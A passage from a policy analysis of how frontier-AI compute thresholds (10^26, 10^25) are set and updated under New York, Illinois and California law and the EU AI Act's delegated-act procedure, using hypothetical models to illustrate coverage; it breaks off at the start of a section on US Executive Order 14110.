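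Developers also get notice of changes, which they need because they plan large training runs well in advance. New York's amendment gave them about nine months before its start date of 1 January 2027, and Illinois's gave them about six months before the first filings. The Omnibus gave less notice. Companies that had spent money preparing for August 2026 learned for certain only in July that they had more than a year longer. The change was in companies' favour, but those that had prepared on time gained least from it.

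Another argument is that nobody can quietly change a number in a statute. Changing 10^26 would take a public bill and a vote, but changes to the words around it can be harder to notice. New York bills normally mark deleted text with brackets, but bill 8828 repealed the old article as a block, so readers have to compare the two versions to see that the distillation clause is gone. For companies that distil frontier models, losing that clause probably mattered more than a modest change to the main threshold would have.

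In 2026, New York and Illinois each had an AI bill open and time to pass it, and both chose the number that California had chosen the year before. The usual complaint that legislatures are too busy to keep fixed numbers current is probably right over the long run, but it doesn't explain these choices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the states. Matching numbers are easier for developers to follow, but they also make each state more reluctant to be the first to change its number.

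Having three separate statutes also makes it harder to raise a threshold than to lower one. New York's act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a company offering a model nationwide that was trained with 3 × 10^26 would still have duties in New York and Illinois. All three legislatures would have to act to remove its duties everywhere. If just one of them lowered its threshold to 10^25, every developer offering models nationwide would have to comply with the lower figure in that state. It is therefore easier to fix thresholds that cover too few models than thresholds that cover too many, assuming that a legislature wants to fix either.

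The more serious objection is that opening a law to change one number exposes the rest of it to renegotiation. New York's amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90% and removed the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But it also added duties for smaller frontier developers and created an office to supervise the act. A legislator who wanted only to tighten the distillation clause would have reason to hesitate before reopening such a compromise. The same risk exists in the EU, where a law meant to simplify the AI Act also added prohibitions and gave new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.

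Narrow bills are possible. In May 2026, less than two months after the RAISE amendment became law, its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced Senate Bill 10456 (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill would add one section to the act, requiring the new office to set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks by July 2028. A bill to change the 10^26 threshold could be even shorter, but the legislature's rules would not stop other members from attaching their own amendments to it.

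## California's move from agency power to annual advice

California considered a much stronger way of updating its compute threshold before it settled on yearly advice. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let a state agency reset the threshold. SB 53, the 2025 bill that became law, gave the Attorney General a similar power until less than four weeks before the governor signed it.

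### The agency power in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models". According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, until the end of 2026 these would have been models trained using more than 10^26 operations, with compute costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations would have created a new covered model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also lists a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

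SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, to issue regulations setting both compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. If the agency missed the date, the original definition would have stayed in force until it acted, according to the bill's text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

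The agency could not change the dollar figures, as Inside Global Tech points out, and these rose only with inflation. It could therefore have corrected over-capture by raising the 10^26 compute figure, but could have done very little about under-capture. At the chip prices assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the compute figure past that point would have had no effect, because any model trained with less compute would have cost less than $100 million and failed the cost test. If chip prices had halved, the cost test would have been the stricter of the two, as in New York's first version, and lowering the compute figure by any amount would have had no effect. The hypothetical Wren, which cost $5.6 million to train, would have stayed outside the bill wherever the agency set the compute figure.

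### The veto and the working group

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes much of his message in its September analysis of SB 53. He objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them, and wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

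The quoted passages don't mention that SB 1047 already let an agency update the compute threshold. But that power would not have answered Newsom's main complaint, because a compute threshold measures size wherever it is set, and the $100 million cost test would still have excluded small models.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to propose a better approach. Their June 2025 report recommended that lawmakers have a way to change both a threshold's value and the quantity it measures. It suggested that compute thresholds, if lawmakers used them at all, might work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. It also advised against general tests of company size, partly because a small company can build a risky model.

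### The Attorney General's power and its removal

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 followed the first recommendation closely. It covered any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General would define the term by regulation, and the original definition would apply until a regulation existed.

This power was broader than the one in SB 1047 because it covered the whole definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its July analysis that the Attorney General could add tests based on a model's capabilities or a developer's finances. The committee supported this flexibility because more efficient training might reduce the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, and because compute might stop being the best proxy for that risk.

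The draft also limited the power. A new definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he could not add them to the definition himself and had to report the finding promptly to the legislature with a proposal.

A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the power in July. It agreed that the law needed to adapt, but argued that an official without subject expertise should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over whom the law covered. It also noted that the committee's analysis described the yearly update as a requirement, while the text said only that the Attorney General "may" adopt regulations. He could therefore have done nothing for five years. The coalition suggested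 that a yearly review by a legislative committee might do more to keep the definition current, but did not recommend one.

Amendments of 5 September removed the Attorney General's power and instead required the Department of Technology to advise the legislature. The September analysis lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis gives no separate reason for removing the power, but the July objections are the most likely explanation.

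| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Government Operations Agency, with approval from the Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
| Must it act every year? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the result binding? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it can address | The compute figures | The whole definition of "large developer" | Three definitions |
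| If nobody acts | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays |

The same amendments that removed the quickest way to change the compute threshold also made the threshold more important. In the July draft, a developer that had trained one model above 10^26 operations also owed duties for its other foundation models, though its safety protocol could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk. The September version dropped foundation models below the threshold. Suppose a large company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a better one with 6 × 10^25. The July draft would have covered the second model unless the company could justify excluding it, but the enacted law requires no transparency report for it.

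### What the department has to review

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the section that replaced the Attorney General's power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to update three definitions. The updates should keep the definitions in line with technology, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. Each definition also has an aim of its own:

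- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to frontier developers with ample resources.

None of these aims mentions danger. The legislature has told the department to follow the frontier, which probably means raising the threshold as training runs grow. Yet the September analysis justified the review by repeating that a model capable of catastrophic harm may come to need less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The department could try to reconcile the two by relying on the law's general purposes, which include reducing catastrophic risk. But a recommendation to cover a model like Wren, which is dangerous but far behind the frontier, would fit the stated aims badly. The legislature also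 dropped the July draft's duty to report promptly on risks from smaller developers.

The meaning of "the frontier" is also unclear. If training runs had grown fivefold a year since Grok-3, the largest would use about 9 × 10^27 FLOP when the first report is due, about 90 times California's threshold of 10^26. The threshold would then be far too low if the frontier means the largest training runs. But several of the most capable models of 2025 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a department that measured the frontier by ability might conclude that the threshold was too high.

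The section lists five sets of considerations for the department to weigh, and gives no order of priority.

1. The department must look at similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk. It must also align with a definition in a federal law or regulation, so far as this is consistent with the purposes of the California act.
2. It must take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
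3. It must consider whether a developer can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the law will apply, and should aim for earlier answers where possible.
4. It must consider how complicated it is to work out whether the law covers a person or model, and should aim for simpler tests.
5. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The third and fourth considerations favour compute, so it would be awkward for the department to recommend a capability test, even though the September analysis mentions that option. A two-stage test might satisfy more of the considerations. Developers could use compute to see in advance whether a model might come under the law, and tests after training could then exempt harmless models. This would suit Heron, the hypothetical writing assistant, but it would make the rule more complicated.

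The July draft had nearly the same list for the Attorney General, but without the duty to align with federal definitions. That duty has little effect at present. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a recent federal executive order on frontier models sets no compute figure and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. If the director chose a figure, it would probably not count as a federal "law or regulation", though the department might have to consider it as guidance. If Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 operations, the department would have to recommend that figure unless it conflicted with the purposes of SB 53. California's threshold would still be 10^26 until the legislature changed it.

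### How later fine-tuning counts

SB 1047 measured fine-tuning against its own threshold, whereas SB 53 adds it to the total for the original training run. That total also covers other later training and significant changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page for people who want to comment on the definitions.

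Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Six months later the developer updates the model with another 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. The updated model is a frontier model, although no single stage of its training reached the threshold.

The calculation is harder when a second company does the fine-tuning. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open model Qwen. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and had to count Alibaba's compute, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not be able to tell, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used.

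The example is a little far-fetched for now. According to Epoch AI's figures, training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so Airbnb would have to add more than 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP of its own, at a cost of about $128 million. The example will become more realistic as companies release larger open models.

The definition of "frontier developer" may also protect Airbnb. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that adds a small amount of fine-tuning to somebody else's model hasn't used that much itself. On this reading, the second company in the earlier example, which added 2 × 10^25 operations to another company's 9 × 10^25, would have a frontier model but wouldn't be a frontier developer, so it would owe none of the developer's duties. The July draft also counted modifications but lacked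 the words "the developer applies", so their addition supports this reading. But the definition refers back to a total that includes "the original training run", without specifying whose, so a court could decide either way.

If the narrower reading is right, the law has a gap. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor and Harvey could build products near the frontier on open models and face little oversight. He proposes counting everybody's compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He also suggests that the department may need to count a teacher model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is a frontier model. This would cover Wren if its teacher was trained with enough compute.

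Both ideas fit poorly with the criteria on the department's list. Outsiders would struggle to verify how much of a company's business is AI development, and a developer who distils another company's model may not know how much compute that company used. Curl also says the department can update the definition, but the department can only recommend that the legislature do so.

### The first report

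The department has consulted the public but does not appear to have published a draft. Its online form asked for views on each of the three definitions, and it promised to review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. It also planned information sessions on how to submit comments. Its privacy notice allows it to publish all the responses with respondents' names, which would let outsiders compare the responses with the department's advice.

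In August 2026, California's register of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first deadline is still to come, so the missing filing isn't evidence of delay. The entry lists due dates up to 2039 and gives no end date for the duty to report.

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom published recommendations from a different group of experts, whom he had convened by executive order in September. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main proposals, which include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as recommendations for legislation. Neither account mentions a new compute figure.

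These proposals could still affect the threshold. Legislators could easily add new definitions to a large AI safety bill in 2027. Errors in those definitions would then have greater consequences, because a company just above the threshold might have to pay for independent testing as well as publish documents. Newsom won't be in office to sign or veto such a bill, since his final term ends in early January 2027.

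### From a recommendation to a binding number

Suppose the department delivers its report on 1 January 2027 and recommends a threshold of 10^27. A legislator must introduce a bill, which normally must wait 30 days before a committee can hear it. Both chambers must then pass it, and the governor must sign it or let it become law without a signature. California passes many bills at the end of the session. In 2026 the legislature finished on 31 August and the governor had until 30 September to act, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The 2027 session should end a little later, as the 2025 session did.

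An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the following year, as SB 53 did three months after Newsom signed it. The earliest realistic date for a new threshold is therefore 1 January 2028, also the day the department's second report is due. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, by then they will be about 38 times as large as when SB 53 became law, and about 13 times as large as when the department stopped taking comments. If the bill doesn't pass until the 2028 session, the date becomes 1 January 2029, and the runs will have grown another fivefold.

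An urgency bill could be faster because it takes effect as soon as it becomes law, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If California introduced one on 4 January and moved as quickly as New York did with its replacement for the RAISE Act, which took 78 days, the new number could take effect in late March 2027. The bill might get the votes, since an earlier version of SB 53 passed the state senate by 37 to 0, but it is hard to see why legislators would treat an outdated definition as urgent.

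The Attorney General could have had a new definition ready for 1 January 2027. He would presumably have had to start well before then, because California agencies normally have to invite public comment on a proposed regulation and send it to another state office for legal review. Given those steps, "unfettered" also seems too strong a word for the power that the trade groups opposed.

### What the legislature kept and what it gave up

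By choosing advice, the legislature kept control over whether the law's scope changes. Under the July draft, it could have passed a bill to reverse any regulation it disliked, but if legislators had been too busy or divided to do so, the Attorney General's new definition would have stood. Under SB 53, the old definition stands unless the legislature changes it, and section 22757.14 doesn't require the legislature to hold a hearing, take a vote or reply to the department.

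Apart from the general case for leaving such choices to elected legislators, a good argument for this arrangement is that the July draft would have let the official who enforces the law also decide whom to enforce it against. The argument about expertise is weaker, because the Department of Technology usually approves and oversees the state's own IT projects, and that work isn't obviously better preparation for judging frontier models than the Attorney General's.

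The enacted version also improves on the July draft in one respect, because it requires the department to review the definitions every year, whereas the draft would have let the Attorney General ignore them. The department's advice might be useful in New York and Illinois, which use the same figures, even if California's legislators ignore it.

The change matters most for rich companies whose best models fall below 10^26 operations. If a company with billions in revenue trained a leading model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and had never trained a larger one, it would have no obligations under SB 53. Under the July draft, the Attorney General could have added a capability test by regulation to cover that company. Now that would require a new statute. Much less has changed for small developers of dangerous models, because the July draft also left it to the legislature to cover them.

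If the legislature ignores advice to raise the number, the harm is smaller, because the transparency report that SB 53 requires from a smaller frontier developer is short. It mostly consists of a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions. Mondaq's article on the Illinois act cites a projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030, so the law would cover a growing number of developers like Heron's. If California adds heavier duties in 2027 and applies them to every frontier developer, the burden on these companies will no longer be minor. The trade groups that opposed the Attorney General's power may then regret losing it, because he could have exempted such companies without waiting for a bill.

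## The European Commission's power to amend the systemic-risk threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP by a delegated act, a binding measure that changes non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's Attorney General would have had much the same power, but the state legislature removed it in September 2025. The Commission has held its power since August 2024, and by January 2025 France was asking the Commission to use it, but the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in late 2026.

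### What Article 51(3) allows

In the European Commission's online text, the paragraph begins "The Commission shall adopt delegated acts", and in EU legislation "shall" normally creates a duty. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating draft from December, instead used "is empowered to adopt", which would have left the choice to the Commission. The final version requires the Commission to act, but only "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", a condition the draft lacked. The Act names nobody else to decide when that is, so in practice the Commission decides.

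Such an act can "amend the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and "supplement benchmarks and indicators". Only paragraph 2 contains a number. Paragraph 1 contains the general test of high-impact capabilities and the alternative route of a Commission decision, so it is unclear what threshold it contains that could be amended. The plural may be careless drafting, since the 2023 draft referred just as loosely to thresholds "in the paragraphs above".

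Amending a law means changing its existing text, and supplementing it means adding to it. The Commission can therefore raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that would help show whether a model has high-impact capabilities. It probably can't replace training compute with a different measure, such as training and inference compute combined, because amending a threshold most naturally means changing its level. If it did, a developer brought under the law by the new measure would have a decent argument that the Commission had exceeded its power.

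The sentence gives two examples of developments that might justify a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second a reason to raise it. The reference to the state of the art seems to favour raising it, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that only equals GPT-4 no longer meets that definition. But if future leading models took less compute than their predecessors, as GPT-5 probably did, the same reference would support lowering the threshold.

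In one delegated act, the Commission could also raise the threshold to 10^27, which would free the hypothetical Heron from the presumption, and add a benchmark for dangerous biological knowledge, which might bring in Wren. The drawback of a benchmark is that developers can't know a model's score before training it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls capability evaluations the best measure in principle. But it warns against relying fully on benchmarks for now, because models soon reach the top scores and testers keep replacing the tests.

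### The neighbouring powers

The Commission has a separate power over the designation criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's size, training data, test results and number of users. One criterion has its own threshold, which presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Under Article 52(4), the Commission "is empowered" to specify and update these criteria, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the amended text. Negotiators dropped this optional wording from Article 51(3), but here it means the Commission has no duty to keep Annex XIII current.

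Articles 6 and 7 give the Commission similar powers over high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit. It can add uses to the high-risk list, remove them, and adjust the exemptions. These powers come with stricter conditions. A new use must pose at least as much risk as those already on the list, and a removal must not reduce the overall level of protection. Article 51(3) has no such condition, so the Commission could raise the compute threshold without showing that people would remain equally well protected.

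### From draft to binding number

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces Article 97, which sets out most of the procedure for all of these powers.

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts chosen by each member state. They give advice and have no vote.
2. It normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. This step comes from the Commission's general consultation practice, not from Article 97.
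3. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both tell the Commission earlier that they won't object, the wait ends.
5. If neither objects, the Commission publishes the act, which takes effect on the date it specifies.

Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members (361 of 720), so absences help the act pass. The Council needs a qualified majority of member states, so France and Germany could not block a new threshold by themselves. Neither Parliament nor the Council can rewrite the threshold.

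Article 97 fixes only the objection period. The other durations below are estimates, and the count starts when the Commission publishes a finished draft.

| Step | Fastest plausible | Ordinary | With an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and public consultation | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Revision, translation and adoption | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Objection period | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
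| Publication and entry into force | 1 week | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| **Total** | **13 weeks** | **28 weeks** | **41 weeks** |
| Growth of the largest training run at 5× a year | 1.5× | 2.4× | 3.6× |

A delegated act changing the threshold could enter into force within three months only if Parliament and the Council both cleared it quickly, which is unlikely because the threshold is politically sensitive. Six to seven months is a better guess. That is only slightly faster than the Digital Omnibus, an ordinary law that took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. The greater advantage of a delegated act is that it needs no vote in its favour and nobody can attach unrelated amendments to it.

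The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews on the same terms as the newer powers in the Omnibus. The Commission must report on it by about the start of November 2028. Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time, but existing delegated acts stay in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament revoked the power a year later, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until the EU passed new legislation. If Parliament disliked the new threshold, it would do much better to object within the three months.

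### Whether a tenfold change would go too far

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate power only over its "non-essential elements". The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The treaty does not define which elements are essential. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that only the legislature may adopt rules that require political choices weighing conflicting interests.

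The compute threshold is arguably such a choice, because it determines in practice which companies owe the heavier duties. Raising it tenfold would release all but two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list from those duties.

The argument that the Commission may raise the threshold to 10^26 is stronger. The legislature expressly allowed the Commission to amend this number, and the Act's recitals call it an "initial" threshold that the Commission should adjust over time. The threshold also creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, which are the basis for the systemic-risk category. The legislature defined those capabilities in Article 3, and Article 51(3) gives the Commission no power to change that definition. A tenfold increase also matters less than it seems to, because at fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run increases 125-fold in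 three years. If negotiators meant 10^25 to mark the frontier in December 2023, the equivalent figure in December 2026 would be about 1.25 × 10^27, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would only partly account for that growth.

The Commission could still exceed its power by changing the threshold too much. Raising it to 10^30 floating-point operations would leave no model covered by the presumption, which would in effect repeal paragraph 2. A delegated act that rewrote the test in paragraph 1 would also be open to legal challenge, even if it left the threshold unchanged.

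The Commission's reasons for changing the threshold might cause more legal trouble than the size of the new number. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art, not to relieve European companies. The Commission would have a strong legal case for raising it to 10^26 because training runs had grown, but if its papers showed that it had done so to spare particular companies, an opponent could ask the Court to annul the act for misuse of power.

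### Two years of requests

In a document of 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) describe the document in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex. France also wanted a pause in new legislation, which made a delegated act an obvious choice because it could change the threshold without reopening the Act.

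The industry submission in the German register also recommended raising the threshold, specifically to 10^26 and ideally before the August date, because 10^25 was capturing less capable models that legislators hadn't intended to cover.

By July, Germany was pressing for a higher threshold as well. Both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A rise to 10^26 would help France's Mistral, since Epoch's estimate for Mistral Large is barely above 10^25. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, also supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national representatives sit. It preferred to handle the question separately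 from its wider simplification of digital rules.

The August date passed with the threshold unchanged. Public reports don't make clear what member states heard about it in September. ERTICO's *AI strategy and implementation of the AI Act* reprints a Commission account of an October Board meeting, which included an update on the first months of the general-purpose rules. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six reports on general-purpose models that same month, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025). A study from the Centre has recommended raising the threshold to 10^26.

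An internal Commission list from February 2026 ranked the measures the Act still needed. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, also reports that the Commission gave the criteria for designating a model lower priority. If both reports are right, the Commission planned to review the threshold in Article 51 and leave the criteria in Annex XIII for later. LexisNexis adds that it was unclear whether lower priority ruled out action in 2026.

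The Commission had made reviewing the threshold a priority, but by 9 April 2026 it still hadn't committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The article reports that experts and governments had asked for an update and that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The measure at the top of the February list, which sets out how the Commission will investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models, is further along. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes a published draft.

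No draft act on the threshold appears to have followed by late November 2026.

Delays in updating the threshold mattered less before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Late that month it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and by October it was reviewing their answers on safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports this along with a defence of the Act by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She argued that the Act can keep up with developments because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and a scientific panel of 60 experts advises on them. Both are strengths, but neither changes the threshold that determines which providers must notify the Commission.

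The Commission has never published a full explanation for waiting. One plausible reason is that the evidence supports both a higher threshold and a lower one, so any choice would draw objections. Another is that companies were still working out how to comply, and changing the threshold just as the duties began would have made planning harder. Bertuzzi similarly describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable.

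### A model caught between two thresholds

Suppose a company releases a model called Egret in March 2026, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company notifies the Commission, doesn't dispute the presumption, and takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. On 4 January 2027 the Commission publishes a draft act that raises the threshold to 10^26. On the ordinary timetable the act takes effect on 19 July 2027, and Egret is then well below the new threshold.

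Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, including technical documentation and a copyright policy, regardless of the threshold. The additional duties for systemic-risk models, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises, include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. If Egret leaves the systemic-risk category, its duties change as follows.

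| Duty | Before the change | After, if Egret is closed | After, if Egret is open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Yes | No | No |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Yes | No | No |
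| Reporting serious incidents | Yes | No | No |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | Yes | No | No |

The last column shows that a higher threshold would remove more duties for open-source developers than for others. The Act exempts qualifying open-source models from the two documentation duties unless they have systemic risk, as Arab48 explains. Leaving the category would therefore end six of the eight duties for an open-source Egret and four for a closed one.

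The same change would affect the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter covers only providers of models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A company whose only such model was Egret would no longer have a legal reason to follow that chapter, though it might have promised customers that it would.

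All this assumes that Egret leaves the category, but under the text it might not. Raising the threshold removes the presumption that Egret has high-impact capabilities but doesn't change the underlying test in Article 51(1). If Egret's test scores matched those of the best models in July 2027, it would still belong in the category despite having used 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The company could no longer infer Egret's status from its training compute and would have to assess the model's capabilities itself or wait for the Commission to do so.

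The Act also has no procedure for a model to leave the category in this way. Article 52(5) lets a provider ask for reassessment only if the Commission designated the model by decision, and Egret entered through the presumption instead. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep its public list of systemic-risk models up to date, so it would presumably have to remove Egret. But the article sets no deadline for this, and it doesn't make a provider's duties depend on the list. A cautious company would probably keep testing until the Commission confirmed in writing that Egret had left the category.

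If a model with exactly the same compute had instead been designated by a decision, raising the threshold wouldn't cancel that decision. The provider would have to request reassessment, at the earliest six months after the decision, and give new and detailed reasons. Whether a higher compute threshold counts as a new reason is uncertain, since the Commission has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII.

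If the company failed to report a serious incident in May 2027, a later change in the threshold would not normally excuse it, because the duty applied at the time. But EU law sometimes lets offenders benefit from a later, more lenient rule on penalties, and the company's lawyers would surely invoke that principle. The Commission could avoid most of these disputes by including a transitional clause in the delegated act, with an exit date, a rule for pending cases and an automatic review of designated models.

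The timing is more urgent because of older models. Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. If the new threshold took effect on 19 July 2027, many of the 31 models that Epoch places between 10^25 and 10^26 could drop out of the systemic-risk category two weeks before that deadline. Once their providers had seen the draft, they would have little reason to finish expensive preparations. They would then be late to comply if the Commission abandoned the draft or Parliament objected to it.

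A delegated act that lowered the threshold would also need a transitional clause. If the Commission reduced it to 3 × 10^24 to cover efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, providers newly above the threshold would have two weeks to notify the Commission. Article 52 gives no extra time for models that were already on the market when the threshold changed.

### Can anyone force the Commission to act?

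Article 265 of the same treaty lets a member state or another EU institution sue the Commission for failing to act. The claimant must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond adequately. Companies and campaign groups can sue only in narrow circumstances, because a general rule about thresholds isn't addressed to them. A realistic claimant would be France, Germany or the European Parliament.

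Sweden won a case of this kind in 2015. An EU regulation on biocides, which are products such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt, by 13 December 2013, delegated acts setting criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date and argued that it needed to assess the impact of the criteria first. The EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in a clear duty. Even so, it didn't adopt the criteria for biocides until 2017.

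Article 51(3) also says "shall adopt", but it sets no date. LexisNexis notes that the Commission may choose when to adopt measures of this kind if the underlying law doesn't specify timing. Article 51(3) does require action "when necessary", however, and a claimant could argue that it is necessary now. The largest training runs have grown many times over since negotiators chose 10^25, and models well behind the frontier now exceed it. If the Commission's own research arm favours a higher number, the Commission has a harder time claiming that the present one reflects the state of the art.

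The Commission would reply that necessity is a technical judgement and that the evidence is mixed. EU courts usually give it wide discretion on such questions and intervene only if it has made a manifest error. The Commission could also point to providers' right to rebut the presumption and to its own power to designate models below the threshold, both of which reduce the harm from an outdated threshold. On present evidence the Commission would probably win, though its case would weaken if it went years without publishing a reasoned assessment.

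Winning might not give the claimant what it wanted either. If the court declared that the Commission had failed to act, the Commission would have to comply, but the court couldn't choose the new threshold. France might sue to get 10^26 and receive 3 × 10^25, or a lower compute figure combined with benchmarks.

Parliament and the Council have few ways outside court to press the Commission to amend the threshold. They can revoke the delegation, but that would take away the power they want the Commission to use. They can also ask for an explanation at any time, but Article 97 doesn't require the Commission to give one in writing until its report due in late 2028. The Commission can meet that requirement without proposing a new threshold.

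## The US Commerce Department's update authority under Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce much broader power to update thresholds than the European Commission has. The Commission can change one number, and Parliament or the Council can block the change. The Secretary could change the number, the quantity it measured and the wording around it, and Congress had no formal chance to object. The power lasted less than fifteen months, and no change to the thresholds became final.

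### What section 4.2(b) let the Secretary do

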